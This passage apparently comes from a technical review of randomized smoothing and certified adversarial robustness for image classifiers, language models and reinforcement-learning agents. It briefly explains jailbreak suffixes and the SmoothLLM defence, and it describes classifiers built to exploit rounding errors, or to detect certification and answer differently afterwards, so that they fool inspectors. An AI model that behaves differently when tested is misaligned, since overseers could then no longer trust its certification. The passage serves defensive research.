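Two proposals from 2026 try to avoid running the network thousands of times per picture. The method of Lin and colleagues runs it once and approximates the results of the other runs. Near the clean picture, they replace most of the network with a linear function, which turns Gaussian noise in the pixels into roughly Gaussian noise in the class scores. They convert the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Sampling from it takes little compute. They count how often class A has the highest probability in the samples, compute a lower confidence bound as CERTIFY does, and put the bound into the radius formula. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, and stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing without training on noise.

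There is reason to be cautious about the second claim. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical justification for their certificates, but the confidence bound in the last step covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the gap between that distribution and the network's behavior under real noise. Their linear approximation also assumes that the noise is small. For the same network and the same σ, a larger radius can come only from a higher estimate of p_A. Direct counting with 100,000 samples already estimates p_A to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so except close to the sampling limit, a correct estimate can't be much higher.

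Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. They replace the full certificate with a quick test, which might approve a picture when the classifier's top score exceeds a threshold. They use a sample of unlabelled pictures to set the threshold so that, on average, the test approves at most a chosen share of future pictures despite an attack having changed their answer. In their ImageNet experiment, that share was 5%, the radius was 0.14 and σ was 0.5. Ordinary smoothing used 2,000 runs of the network per picture and certified 70% of pictures. The quick test certified 56% with a single run, or 51 runs including the vote that chooses the label. When they ran the full certificate on every picture that the quick test rejected, they certified 72% with an average of 829 runs.

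CERTIFY's error rate of one in a thousand holds for each picture separately, whereas the 5% is an average over pictures drawn from the same source as the calibration sample. Some kinds of picture may do much worse than that average, and an adversary who can choose which pictures to attack would look for those. An average guarantee may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but it is poorly suited to a system where one particular mistake is catastrophic.

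### Networks that are Lipschitz by construction

A designer can also obtain a certificate without noise by building a network whose class scores have a known Lipschitz constant L. If the top score exceeds the next by m, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of m/(L√2), according to the formula in Brau and colleagues. One run of the network gives m, and the result is certain rather than very probable. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L, but in an ordinary network this product is so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore restrict each layer, typically to matrices that preserve distances, and train the network to make m large.

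These restrictions used to keep such networks small and weak on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters and found that certified accuracy kept rising with size. At radius 1, their best network certifies 22.4% of ImageNet pictures, up from 14.2% for the previous design. Smoothing still does much better at this radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues reached 54% in 2022, though with a classifier trained on additional data. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt reaches 41.2%, while Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56% for smoothing. For a device that has to certify each decision within milliseconds, being able to certify in a single run may matter more than the difference in accuracy.

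A program that certifies robustness can contain errors even when the mathematics behind it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one well-known certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program reported 98.42% of a test set as robust, but attacks within the certified distance succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58%. A common cause of such errors is a numerical method that approaches L from below, because stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large.

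### What smoothing certifies in a language model

Brau and colleagues explain that the attention layers language models rely on, which combine information from different words, are not Lipschitz. They know of no network with attention layers whose certified radii are comparable to those of older image networks. Smoothing doesn't require a Lipschitz network, but Gaussian noise can't be added to a word. One alternative is to replace random words with a placeholder.

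Suppose the system hides each word independently with probability h, and an adversary replaces r words of a text. With probability hʳ, all the replaced words are hidden, and the model receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The probability of any answer can therefore change by at most 1 − hʳ. If the system hides 90% of the words and the adversary replaces three, this limit is 0.271. A text classifier whose top class has a probability above 0.771 will therefore keep its answer, because the probability of that class stays above one half.

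The drawback is that the model has to classify the text from a tenth of its words. *CluCERT* (2025) objects that hiding words destroys meaning and grammar, and that the resulting certificates are ineffective against attacks that preserve the meaning. The formula explains the second problem, because a paraphrase that replaces fifteen words could change a probability by up to 0.79, which is more than any certificate can cover. CluCERT instead filters the text down to its core content and computes the radius from the filtered version. That radius counts changes to the filtered text, so how well it protects against changes to the original depends on how the filter handles them.

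All of this concerns a model that chooses from a short list of labels. When a model writes freely, two noisy copies of a prompt rarely lead to the same text, so no single answer can win a majority. *SmoothLLM* (2023) gets around this by voting on a yes-or-no property of the output. It defends against jailbreaks, in which an attacker adds a string of characters to a harmful request so that the model complies. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model has complied. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability q, the chance that the defence succeeds is the probability that at least half of the N copies do so:

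P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) qᵗ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and q = 0.8, this is about 0.994.

The arithmetic is sound, but q comes from an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM assumes that the attacker's string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by letting a small fraction of the altered strings still succeed. But someone has to estimate that fraction from known attacks, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds a sturdier string. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues covers every change below a certain size, including those from unknown attacks.

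In models that accept both images and text, Gaussian noise can again be added to the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies such models against changes to the image but not to the text prompt. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, reports that certification suits the components that process images, but that current guarantees largely don't cover how a model generates an answer word by word or follows instructions.

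## What does a certificate guarantee, and for which system?

CERTIFY computes its radius for the ideal smoothed classifier, which averages over every possible noise draw. A deployed system can take only a finite number of draws, so it differs from the ideal classifier. How much of the theorem's guarantee applies to it depends on how it uses the noise.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture x "cat", so the certified radius is 0.64. An adversary changes x by 0.6 to produce x′. The table lists what the theorem guarantees for four systems that might classify x′.

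| System | How it answers | Guarantee at x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | Runs once, without noise | None |
| Ideal smoothed classifier | Averages over all the noise and returns the most probable class | "Cat" |
| Majority-vote system | Runs PREDICT with 100 noisy copies and α = 0.001 | "Cat" or an abstention, with probability at least 99.9% |
| Single-draw system | Runs once, on one noisy copy | "Cat" with probability at least 53% |

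The base classifier gets no guarantee because its answer at any single point x′ could change to "dog" without changing the smoothed probabilities, which are averages over Gaussian noise. A classifier with one flat boundary between two classes is an exception, since smoothing doesn't change its answers. With curved boundaries, the base classifier can be either more or less robust than its smoothed version. For example, an ImageNet classifier could answer "cat" within a distance of 50 from x and "dog" everywhere else. No change to x smaller than 50 can change its answer. But noise with σ = 0.25 moves the picture by about 97, so nearly every noisy copy is classified as "dog", and so the smoothed answer at x is also "dog". *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) shows the opposite case on a real network. Along the direction of a successful attack on one picture,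 the smoothed classifier's boundary was about 4 units farther away than the base classifier's.

The majority-vote system matches the ideal one only where the vote is clear. At x′ the probability of "cat" may be as low as 0.533, and PREDICT needs 67 votes out of 100, so it could abstain more than 99% of the time. For PREDICT to answer "cat" at least 95% of the time, that probability must be at least about 0.74. The theorem guarantees a probability that high only within 0.32 of x, which is half the certified radius. With 10,000 votes, the distance rises to 0.61.

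If a system votes over noisy copies of an input and cannot abstain, its answer is almost random near the decision boundary, and exactly on the boundary, using more copies doesn't make it more reliable. Maho and colleagues therefore redefine an adversarial example for such systems as an input that the system misclassifies with at least a chosen probability.

### Constant is not the same as correct

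Even for the ideal smoothed classifier, the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers obscure this when they describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and the answer for the original input may already be wrong. Their example is a useless classifier that returns the same class for every input, always with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, it has a certified radius of 0.34 on every input.

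In experiments, researchers know the true labels, and certified accuracy counts only correct answers. A deployed system doesn't know the true label or whether someone has already altered the picture. If it certifies "cat" with radius 0.64, an adversary who changed the original by less than 0.64 didn't change the answer, because the system would have labeled the original "cat" too. But an adversary who made a larger change may have pushed the picture so far into the wrong class that the system certifies the wrong label with a sizable radius.

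Cullen and colleagues add that publishing radii can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so they want only trusted users to see the radii. This helps only against attackers who can't run the base classifier, because anyone who can run it can estimate the radii.

### One draw, and a thousand draws

The single-draw system can give different labels for the same input. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomized classifier as a rule that assigns each input a probability distribution over labels. The system draws one label from that distribution. The theorem limits how fast the distribution can change as the input changes, which is why the probability of "cat" in the table is at least 53% at x′. Even at x, the system gets one draw in ten wrong on average. The theorem limits a failure probability in the same way, but a low probability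 doesn't rule out failure on the next draw.

Repetition makes this matter. If each independent draw fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N draws is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this probability is about 63%. It passes one half at the 693rd draw. Keeping it below 1% over a thousand draws requires a p of about one in 100,000. This can happen without an adversary, and a policy that draws fresh noise at every step accumulates risk in the same way.

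In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake. They call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, shuffled the results into groups of n, and treated the most frequent answer in each group as one prediction. They compared this with a version that uses the same n noise patterns for every prediction. On the attacker's first attempt, the two are equally accurate on average, because the fixed patterns are themselves a random draw. The random version's accuracy fell with every further attempt, even with the 100 votes that Cohen and colleagues used, while the fixed version's stayed level. The fixed version's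 advantage is an average over pictures. If the random version gets a picture right 30% of the time, the fixed version may well get it wrong every time, in which case the attacker succeeds on the first attempt.

Lucas and colleagues also tested attackers who alter the picture and know the fixed noise. With about five or more noisy copies, these attackers did equally well against smoothing whether the noise was fixed or fresh. They also tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% when alternating between two patterns. Three patterns matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes mostly from deterministic parts of these defences, which for smoothing means combining answers at several points near the picture. They recommend avoiding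 randomness where possible.

### How much a vote repairs

A larger vote removes most of the randomness that a persistent attacker relies on. The table shows the chance that a majority vote between two classes is wrong, for a clear picture and a doubtful one.

| Votes per answer | Clear picture (p_A = 0.9): one answer | Clear picture: at least one error in 1,000 answers | Doubtful picture (p_A = 0.6): one answer | Doubtful picture: at least one error in 1,000 answers |
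|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | almost certain | 0.4 | almost certain |
| 11 | 0.0003 | 0.26 | 0.25 | almost certain |
| 101 | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 | almost certain |
| 1,001 | negligible | negligible | below 10⁻⁹ | below 10⁻⁶ |

So the decline that Lucas and colleagues measured at 100 votes must come largely from doubtful pictures. More votes would shrink that group, but a picture whose top two classes are nearly tied remains vulnerable however many votes are taken.

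Voting also makes some errors permanent. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) observes this in defences that clean a picture with a random process before classifying it. With more runs per vote, the result for each picture more reliably matches what most runs give, whether that is right or wrong. cleverhans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) describes a simple classifier whose defence works only because it is unpredictable. A majority vote makes its answers stable again and returns it to its original level of robustness. Smoothing keeps its certificate under a vote because the guarantee depends on the average, which a larger vote estimates more accurately.

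PREDICT can abstain on doubtful pictures, which reduces wrong answers but doesn't eliminate them, because the error rate α applies to each run separately. If two classes are almost exactly level, PREDICT with 100 votes returns a wrong answer instead of abstaining about 4 times in 10,000. An attacker who makes 1,000 such queries has about a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Nearly all the other queries end in abstention, so an operator who counts abstentions would notice the attack.

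Randomness can also help the defender. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defence as a game and proves that, for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better. For example, if a system chooses by coin toss between two classifiers with different weak spots, after the adversary has committed to an alteration, an attack that fools only one of them works half the time. Against either classifier alone, the right attack would always work. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a randomized defence kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 42% for the usual deterministic training method. But the randomized defence's score is an average over random draws, and an attacker with ten tries against the coin toss succeeds at least once with probability 99.9%. Whether randomness helps therefore depends on whether one success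 in many attempts is enough for the attacker.

Random answers can also hinder an attacker who is looking for an alteration that works. Maho and colleagues ran three attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures, each with up to 2,000 queries. All three locate the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, and random answers near the boundary cause errors in that search. Systems with fewer votes per answer resisted the attacks better, although certification needs more votes. The successful alterations were at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. This is weak evidence of security, since the attacks rely on the classifier giving the same answer each time, and an attacker could repeat each query and take the majority answer. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a way to stop others from copying a classifier by training on its answers, rejects fresh randomness for that reason.

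### Fixing the noise in advance

A designer could draw the noise once and keep it, for example by deriving it from the input so that the same picture always gets the same noise. *ADS-C* uses this kind of per-input randomness and accepts that some inputs will always get a wrong answer. With a smoothed classifier, an attacker could get around this by changing one pixel by one brightness level, because the changed input would get new noise.

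The other option, and the one that Lucas and colleagues tested, is to use the same n draws ε₁, …, εₙ for every input. The system then computes

(1/n) · [h(x + ε₁) + … + h(x + εₙ)].

Using n fixed noise draws gives an average of n shifted copies of the base function, which jumps by up to 1/n wherever one copy jumps. For the cliff, ten fixed draws produce a staircase with ten steps of 0.1, whereas the exact average is a smooth slope. The staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

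In principle, the fixed-noise vote and the ideal smoothed classifier can disagree completely. Suppose a base classifier answers "cat" everywhere except in n tiny pockets around x′ + ε₁, …, x′ + εₙ, where it answers "dog". Noise around x′ almost never lands in those pockets, so the ideal smoothed classifier answers "cat" at x′ with near certainty, while the fixed vote is unanimous for "dog". Lucas and colleagues accept that the certificate no longer holds if the attacker knows the fixed seed. With at least five copies, they found that knowing the noise didn't help their attackers, but this result covers only the attacks they ran, and a better one may exist.

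Pockets like these are unlikely if the designer draws the noise after training the classifier, and it's possible to prove how unlikely. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a majority over t fixed draws performs almost as well as the original random classifier once t is of the order of the logarithm of the number of alterations open to the adversary. Suppose "cat" has probability at least 0.6 at every input that the adversary can reach. At any one of them, the chance that t fixed draws fail to give "cat" a majority is at most exp(−0.02t), by a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality. Adding up these chances over all M reachable inputs gives at most

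M · exp(−0.02t).

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. If the adversary may raise or lower each by one brightness level or leave it alone, M is 3³⁰⁷². Getting the total below 0.001 takes about 170,000 draws, or more than 8 million for an ImageNet picture. The designer could then publish the draws, because the vote is right at all these inputs at once. Each answer would require that many runs of the network, and on CIFAR-10 the protection would cover only changes of length 0.22 or less.

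### Smoothing with no chance involved

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) gets an exact certificate by replacing Gaussian noise with a kind that a computer can enumerate. For each pixel, the method picks a threshold uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least one half. A threshold below 1 splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the method replaces the pixel with the midpoint of the part that contains it. With a threshold of 0.3, a pixel at 0.8 becomes 0.65 and a pixel at 0.1 becomes 0.15. With a threshold above 1, any pixel value becomes 0.5, so the classifier gets no information from that pixel.

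Altering a pixel changes the classifier's input there only if the threshold falls between the old value and the new one. If the adversary moves the pixel by δ, this happens with probability |δ|/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all pixels shows that the classifier's input changes with probability at most s/(2λ), where s is the ℓ1 size of the alteration. The smoothed function is therefore Lipschitz in the ℓ1 norm with constant 1/(2λ).

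Adding up probabilities in this way doesn't require the thresholds to be independent of each other, so a single random number can set all of them. Stored pictures have only 256 brightness levels, which leaves 2λ × 255 settings that differ in effect. With λ = 2, running the base classifier 1,020 times gives the exact average. The installed system is then the ideal smoothed classifier itself, and running it again on the same picture gives the same answer. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.05, the certified ℓ1 radius is λ(p_A − p_B), or 1.7. Levine and Feizi report larger ℓ1 radii than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with less computation.

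*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) had already used enumeration against an adversary who repaints a small square of the picture. The base classifier receives one narrow band of columns at a time, and the system counts the votes from every possible band. If the bands are four pixels wide, a square five pixels wide touches only eight of them, so it can change at most eight votes. Counting every band instead of sampling raised certified accuracy by about 6 percentage points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by about 7 on CIFAR-10. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) extends the threshold method to distance measures that count many small changes even more heavily than ℓ1 does.

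Gaussian noise doesn't allow this shortcut, because the proof for it requires an independent draw for each coordinate, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Levine and Feizi mention one deterministic ℓ2 method, which smooths only a low-dimensional summary of the image and is unlikely to scale to ImageNet. An ℓ1 certificate guarantees little against an ℓ2 adversary. On an ImageNet image, an ℓ1 radius of 1.7 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.004.

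### Is the noise what it claims to be?

All the sampling methods rely on a random number generator. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, and if the generator produces a different distribution, the votes estimate the average for a different smoothed classifier. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) examine what happens when an attacker tampers with the generator. Replacing the Gaussian with a visibly different distribution distorts the certificates but is fairly easy to detect. A subtler manipulation caused robustness to be overstated or understated by a factor of up to 81, while the generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the American standards institute.

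Such tampering has happened before in cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues note that the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted a random number generator with a hidden weakness, and that this generator went into an official standard and a widely used security library. They want NIST to update its tests for safety-critical machine learning. Until then, a buyer who receives a certificate also has to trust whoever supplied the generator.

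The guarantee can fail even when the noise is drawn as the theorem requires, because computers round numbers. The usual format keeps about seven significant digits. When a program adds noise to a pixel, it rounds the sum, and the set of possible results depends slightly on the clean value. The proof needs the noise distributions around two nearby pictures to overlap. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) consider two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by at most two brightness levels at each pixel. They estimate that the probability that a noisy copy of one could also have come from the other is only about 2 in 10 million. A base classifier that looks for traces of rounding can therefore tell the two apart, regardless of the limit the theorem sets in exact arithmetic.

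Voráček and Hein built classifiers that exploit rounding errors to get false certificates. For one with a single number as input, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the smoothed classifier gave a different answer only 0.82 away. Another had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures sorted into two groups, although every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Ordinary networks don't seem to behave this way, and for the ones they tested, correcting the rounding barely changed the certificates. They worry that a manufacturer could use such a classifier to deceive an inspector, as car makers did with diesel engines that detected emissions tests. A base classifier could cheat more simply by counting its calls and answering differently after certification.

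Their repair is to draw the noisy picture directly, in whole brightness levels, instead of adding noise to the original. The program computes the probability of each level in advance, to high precision, from a Gaussian rounded to the nearest level, and then draws using random integers equivalent to fair coin tosses. Rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, and the theorem holds for any base classifier. Certifying an ImageNet picture with 10,000 samples took 8.67 seconds, compared with 8.65 for the usual method. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, both methods certified 50.2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures tested.

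That speed depends on reusing one set of noise samples for every picture. With fresh noise for each picture, an ImageNet picture took 129 seconds. Each certificate still has an error rate of one in a thousand, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of samples could make many certificates wrong at once. The repair also assumes that input values come from a limited set of levels, as they do in stored pictures. Inputs that can take any real value need a more complicated version.

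Certifiers that use no randomness also have rounding problems. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that networks that are Lipschitz by construction can classify two inputs differently on a real computer, even when the inputs are within the certified distance of each other. Voráček and Hein had expected rounding errors to be very small for such networks. The classifications can differ only when the rounding errors exceed the certifier's safety margin plus the amount by which the input passed the check. One remedy is interval arithmetic, in which the program keeps an upper and a lower limit for every number it computes. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) demonstrates it for linear models and exact certifiers, but leaves its use in other certifiers to future work.

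## What can be certified when a smoothed policy acts over many steps?

A classifier can take a vote before it answers, and its answer doesn't change the next picture. A robot has to act at every step, each action affects what its camera records next, and an adversary can watch how the robot reacts to one false picture before making another. Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, is designed for this situation. At each step t, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to its observation o_t and passes the result to the base policy π:

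action at step t = π(o_t + ε_t), with ε_t drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The base policy runs once per step, so the agent is a single-draw system and needs hardly any extra computation.

The adversary adds a change δ_t to the observation. It may choose δ_t after seeing everything that has happened so far, including the noise of earlier steps, but not the current draw. Its only limit is the perturbation budget B for the whole episode:

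√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + ‖δ₃‖² + …) ≤ B.

The adversary can spread this budget evenly or save it for the steps where a mistake matters most. In the video game Pong, the adversary gains little by confusing the agent while the ball is flying away, but a lot by doing so just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle.

### Why the classifier proof fails, and how to repair it

If the adversary had to fix all its changes in advance, the classifier theorem would be enough. The noise draws from all the steps can be concatenated into one Gaussian vector. The attack would shift the mean of that vector by at most B, and the whole episode would be the base function.

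This argument fails if the adversary can react to earlier noise. Suppose the agent receives one number per step, and the adversary adds 0.6σ to the first. The adversary then adds 0.8σ to the second number if the first noise draw was positive, and subtracts 0.8σ if it was negative. (The agent's own action may reveal which case occurred.) In both cases the total perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of exactly σ. But the pairs of noisy observations no longer follow a shifted bell curve, because the attack pushes one half of the curve up and the other half down. The classifier proof gives no bound here because it compares two bell curves of the same shape.

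Kumar and colleagues repair the proof with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first show that for any adversary that acts at random, some fixed rule does at least as much damage. They then work backwards from the last step. With all earlier events fixed, the last change is an ordinary shift of a bell curve, and the worst-case damage depends only on its length. The adversary therefore loses nothing by making this change in one fixed direction and using all its remaining budget. The last change then no longer depends on the noise one step earlier, so the last two changes together are again an ordinary shift. A single change of the same total length at the earlier step does as much damage in the worst case. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first step, which leaves two bell curves a distance B apart.

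*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proves a closely related theorem with a shorter argument from differential privacy. The best test for telling an attacked episode from a clean one uses the ratio of their probability densities, and the logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term per step. Given the past, the random part of each term is Gaussian with variance ‖δ_t‖²/σ². The adversary chooses how to divide the variance among the steps, but if it always uses its full budget, the total is B²/σ² and the sum is exactly Gaussian. If it uses less, the proof adds an imaginary last step that uses the rest. So however the adversary reacts, telling an attacked episode from a clean one is no easier than telling apart two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means a distance B apart.

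The theorem has the same form as the one for classifiers. If an outcome of the episode has probability p without an attack, then under any attack within the budget its probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

and at most the same expression with a plus sign. The outcome can be anything that the record of the episode settles, such as reaching the goal or never touching a pedestrian. If p is 0.99 and B equals σ, the outcome keeps a probability of at least 0.91. Nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the agent or its environment. Kumar and colleagues construct a game that reaches it exactly: the game lasts one step, and the agent wins if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold.

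### False observations in an unchanged world

The proof needs no model of the environment. The probability of an episode is a product of factors, some for the noise and others for how the environment responds to each action. An attack on the observations does not change the environment's factors, so they cancel in the ratio of densities. If the adversary instead changes the environment, for example by pouring oil on the road, it responds differently to the same actions. The factors then no longer cancel, and the theorem gives no bound.

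The guarantee also holds only if the adversary can't alter the observation after the agent has added its noise and can't predict the draws. An adversary who could do either could cancel the noise. The theorem covers errors that aren't malicious, too. A badly calibrated sensor that is off by the same small amount at every step uses up budget just as an attack does.

The theorem also assumes that p is known, so someone has to estimate it by running the smoothed agent many times without an attack, in the environment where it will act. Ten thousand runs in a simulator estimate p only for that simulator. The estimate is also an average over starting positions and randomness in the environment, whereas a classifier's certificate applies to a single image.

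### How length uses up the guarantee

If the adversary changes every observation by 0.1σ, the combined ℓ2 norm of its changes is 0.1σ times the square root of the number of steps. The table shows the probability still guaranteed under this attack for an outcome that has probability 0.99 or 0.9999 without it.

| Steps | Budget B | Guarantee for p = 0.99 | Guarantee for p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
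| 1 | 0.1σ | 0.987 | 0.99985 |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.978 | 0.9997 |
| 100 | σ | 0.91 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 10σ | practically 0 | practically 0 |

For p = 0.99, the guarantee falls to one half after 541 steps. Cutting the failure rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 extends this to only about 1,380 steps.

Holding p fixed also overstates the guarantee for long episodes, since an agent usually has more chances to fail in a longer one. If it fails with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step even without an attack, p is 0.99 for 100 steps but about 0.905 for 1,000. The guarantee after 1,000 steps is then 0.03, instead of the 0.20 obtained by keeping p at 0.99.

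Square-root growth still gives a much stronger guarantee than adding up the damage step by step. A change of 0.1σ can alter the probability of any single action by up to 0.04. Adding 0.04 for every step would reduce the guarantee to zero after 25 steps, while the theorem still gives 0.97. Only the steps at which the adversary interferes count. If it can change ten frames by 0.1σ each, the guarantee is 0.978 however long the episode lasts.

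More noise restores the guarantee but lowers performance. For a 10,000-step episode to have the same guarantee as a 100-step one, the ratio of σ to the change at each step must be ten times as large.

### Tests on four simulated tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two classic control problems and two Atari games.

| Task | Observation | Length of an episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
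| Cartpole (balance a pole on a cart) | 4 numbers | Up to 200 steps | One point for each step survived |
| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 grey pixels | About 100 steps | 1 for scoring the goal, otherwise 0 |
| Freeway (cross a busy road) | 84 × 84 grey pixels | 250 steps | Game score |
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | Position and velocity | Up to 999 steps | 1 for arriving in time, otherwise 0 |

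The agents were trained with noise, then run for 10,000 noisy episodes per setting to compute a lower bound on the average reward with 95% confidence. For Pong and Mountain Car, the average reward is the probability of success, so the theorem applies directly. In Cartpole, the average reward is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to each of the 200 steps. Each probability was bounded separately, with an error rate of 0.025%, and the bounds were added.

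For comparison, they attacked agents without noise, using an attack that saves its budget for steps where, by the agent's own estimates, a wrong action would greatly lower its score. At some attack budgets in Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed minimum average score was higher than the average the undefended agents achieved under this attack.

The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues can't tell whether the certificates are loose or the attack was weak. They point out that a smoothed agent is harder to attack than a smoothed classifier, because the attacker can work out the agent's average behaviour, but the agent acts on a single draw of the noise.

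As with classifiers, the number of samples limits the certificate. Even if an agent wins all 10,000 episodes, its guarantee drops to one half at B = 3.43σ. The episodes also take time to run, but this is done only once, before deployment. One round of Pong took about 0.4 seconds on the graphics card used in the experiments, so 10,000 rounds took over an hour.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals, because the smoothed agent's guarantee was below what the undefended agent achieved under attack. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the theorem's worst case, an environment in which one changed observation can ruin all later rewards. In Pong, little carries over from one round to the next except the positions of the paddles and the ball's momentum, so one false frame can lose the agent about one goal. To lower the average score over n rounds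 by as much as it could lower the score in a single round, an adversary needs about √n times the budget, or 4.6 times for 21 rounds. Certifying against that larger budget takes √n times the noise, and the agent can't play with that much. A better certificate for long games would have to use the fact that the rounds are nearly independent, which this theorem can't do because it assumes nothing about the environment.

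### Certifying each action instead

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies single actions as well as rewards. Its agents use Q-values, a network's estimates of the total future reward after each possible action. The smoothed agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. To find how far the observation can move without changing this action, Wu and colleagues rescale the averages so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1, then put the two highest averages into the classifier's radius formula in place of p_A and p_B. The radius is often small, because a single action may make little difference to the total reward. Rescaled averages of 0.70 and 0.60 give a radius of 0.14σ, and averages of 0.70 and 0.69 give 0.014σ. The agent also has to run its network many times at every step, and the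 method needs estimates of the lowest and highest Q-values from a sample of states.

Certificates for individual actions don't weaken as episodes get longer, unlike a budget for the whole episode. If every state the agent passes through has a certified radius above 0.1σ, an adversary limited to 0.1σ per step can't change any action, even over 10,000 steps. But Kumar and colleagues note that a single state with too small a radius can make the guarantee on total reward useless or impractical to compute. Once one action changes, the agent may reach uncertified states. They also note that earlier methods of certifying actions don't work for continuous actions, such as the acceleration in Mountain Car, which can shift slightly whenever the observation does. As with classifiers, a certified action may still be a bad one.

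Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a highway driving task. The best method depended on the task. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically during the game, which suggests that some phases of play are much easier to attack than others.

Wu and colleagues' simplest certificate for total reward uses the linear Lipschitz bound. An adversary who can change every observation by e over H steps has a total budget of e√H, so the average reward can fall by at most 0.8 · e√H/σ of its range. With e = 0.1σ and H = 100, that is a fall of 0.8. An agent that wins 99% of its games is then guaranteed to win only 19%, compared with 91% under the theorem of Kumar and colleagues. Wu and colleagues call this bound loose and add two others. One bounds a percentile of the reward instead of its average, and the other searches through the episodes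 that remain possible when some actions may change. They report that their certificates often come close to what real attacks achieve. According to *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), however, their method handles only adversaries who don't adapt to what they see.

### Tighter bounds on the average reward

Mu and colleagues certify a policy by finding the lowest average reward among all distributions of episodes within a stated f-divergence of the clean one. A standard result on convex functions reduces this problem to choosing two numbers. They choose these using 1,000 sampled episodes, then use 10,000 fresh ones to compute a final bound that holds with 99% confidence.

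They report higher guaranteed rewards than Kumar and colleagues on Cartpole and Freeway, especially on Freeway at large budgets. The advantage shrinks as σ grows. On Cartpole, the calculation for one budget took 0.016 seconds instead of 0.039, but this saving is negligible compared with the time needed to run 11,000 episodes.

The higher guarantees are puzzling, because the earlier bound can be improved only by reducing sampling error. If an agent's reward falls steadily as one coordinate of the noise rises, an attack on that coordinate lowers the probability of reaching every reward level to the theorem's limit at once, so the average reward falls exactly to the earlier bound. A method that uses only the sampled rewards can't rule out such an agent. Either the new method loses less to sampling error, or its bounds are too high.

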